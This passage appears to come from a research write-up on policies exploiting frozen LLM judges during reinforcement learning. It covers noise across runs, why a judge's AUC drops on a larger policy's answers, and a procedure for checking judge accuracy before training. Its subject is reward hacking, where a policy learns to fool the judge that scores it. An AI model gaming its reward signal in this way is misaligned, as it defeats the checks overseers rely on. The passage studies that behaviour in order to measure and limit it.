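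Across runs of the same pairing, the log of the number of steps to a threshold had a standard deviation of about 0.22. With four runs per pairing, two pairings must differ by a factor of more than about 1.36 for the difference to be distinguishable from this noise. With two runs, the factor is about 1.5. A policy effect of 20% could therefore go undetected.

More runs with the same two policies would still leave the main question open. Neither policy has more than 1.5B parameters, and both are weak at the task. No judge in the study was clearly less capable than its policy, the situation the gap account mainly concerns. The judges also had no special training and gave one-word verdicts without reasoning. In the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, larger policies peaked earlier under reasoning judges, so a policy's capability may matter more with other kinds of judge. A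 better test would use at least three or four policies, some much stronger than the judge, and judges from the policies' own family.

### The same judge is not equally accurate on every policy

A frozen judge gives the same score to the same answer, but two policies don't write the same answers. The 3B Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.844 on the 0.5B policy's answers and 0.808 on the 1.5B policy's. The other three judges that Wang used with both policies were also less accurate on the larger one:

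| Judge | AUC on the 0.5B policy | AUC on the 1.5B policy | Wrong answers accepted at the start, 0.5B and 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.677 | 45%, 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.697 | 45%, 54% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.808 | 27%, 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.873 | 16%, 22% |

A judge's AUC can fall when the policy changes, even if the judge handles each kind of mistake as well as before. As an invented example, suppose it ranks a correct answer above an obviously wrong one 95% of the time, and above a subtly wrong one 65% of the time. If 65% of the small policy's mistakes are obvious and the rest are subtle, the AUC is 0.845. If only 53% of the larger policy's mistakes are obvious, the AUC is 0.809. A modest change in the mix of mistakes could therefore produce the difference that Wang measured.

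The AUC in Wang's correlations is measured on the policy's own answers, so it depends on the policy as well as the judge. This makes the judge account harder to define, because the AUC already includes part of the effect that the gap account attributes to a stronger policy.

The larger policy did not exploit the judges more severely, even though the judges were less accurate on its answers. One possible but untested reason is that more of its answers were correct to begin with. Early in training against the 3B judge, about 24% of the 0.5B policy's sampled answers were correct, compared with 51% of the 1.5B policy's. At the acceptance rates above, about 49% of the answers the judge accepted from the smaller policy would have been correct, compared with about 70% of those it accepted from the larger one. The larger policy may therefore have received more reward for correct answers despite the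 judge's lower AUC.

### Checking the judge before training

Measuring a judge's accuracy on each policy takes far less compute than a training run:

1. Have every initial policy answer the same held-out prompts several times. Wang used 256 problems and eight answers per policy for each.
2. Label the answers with an answer key or the gold evaluator, and calculate the AUC separately for each policy.
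3. Calculate the share of correct answers, and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at a fixed threshold.
4. Repeat the comparison on prompts that both policies get wrong, to see whether the judge has more trouble with the larger policy's writing or only with harder problems.
5. Drop judges that barely beat chance. Wang required an AUC of at least 0.60, which excluded a 0.5B Qwen2.5 judge that scored 0.581.

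The sample should be large enough to detect the difference that matters. With about 2,000 answers per policy, the standard error of a difference in AUC is roughly 0.016 if all the answers are independent, so the 3B judge's difference of 0.036 is a little more than two standard errors. Answers to the same problem are correlated, so the confidence interval should come from resampling whole problems rather than single answers.

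AUC is a reasonable first check, but not a reliable forecast. In a small blind test, it correctly ordered three new judges by how deeply the 0.5B policy would fool them, but a random ordering would be correct one time in six. A predictor that had looked better on the first eight pairings got one of the three comparisons wrong. The check also describes only the start of training, but repeating it on answers from later checkpoints shows whether the judge loses accuracy faster with one policy than with the other.

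If the AUCs differ, a developer who wants to know what happens when a better policy trains against the existing judge should keep that judge and count its lower accuracy as part of the effect. A researcher who wants to know whether larger policies are better at exploiting a judge should also train the larger policy against a somewhat better judge, one whose AUC on that policy's answers matches the original judge's AUC on the smaller policy's answers.
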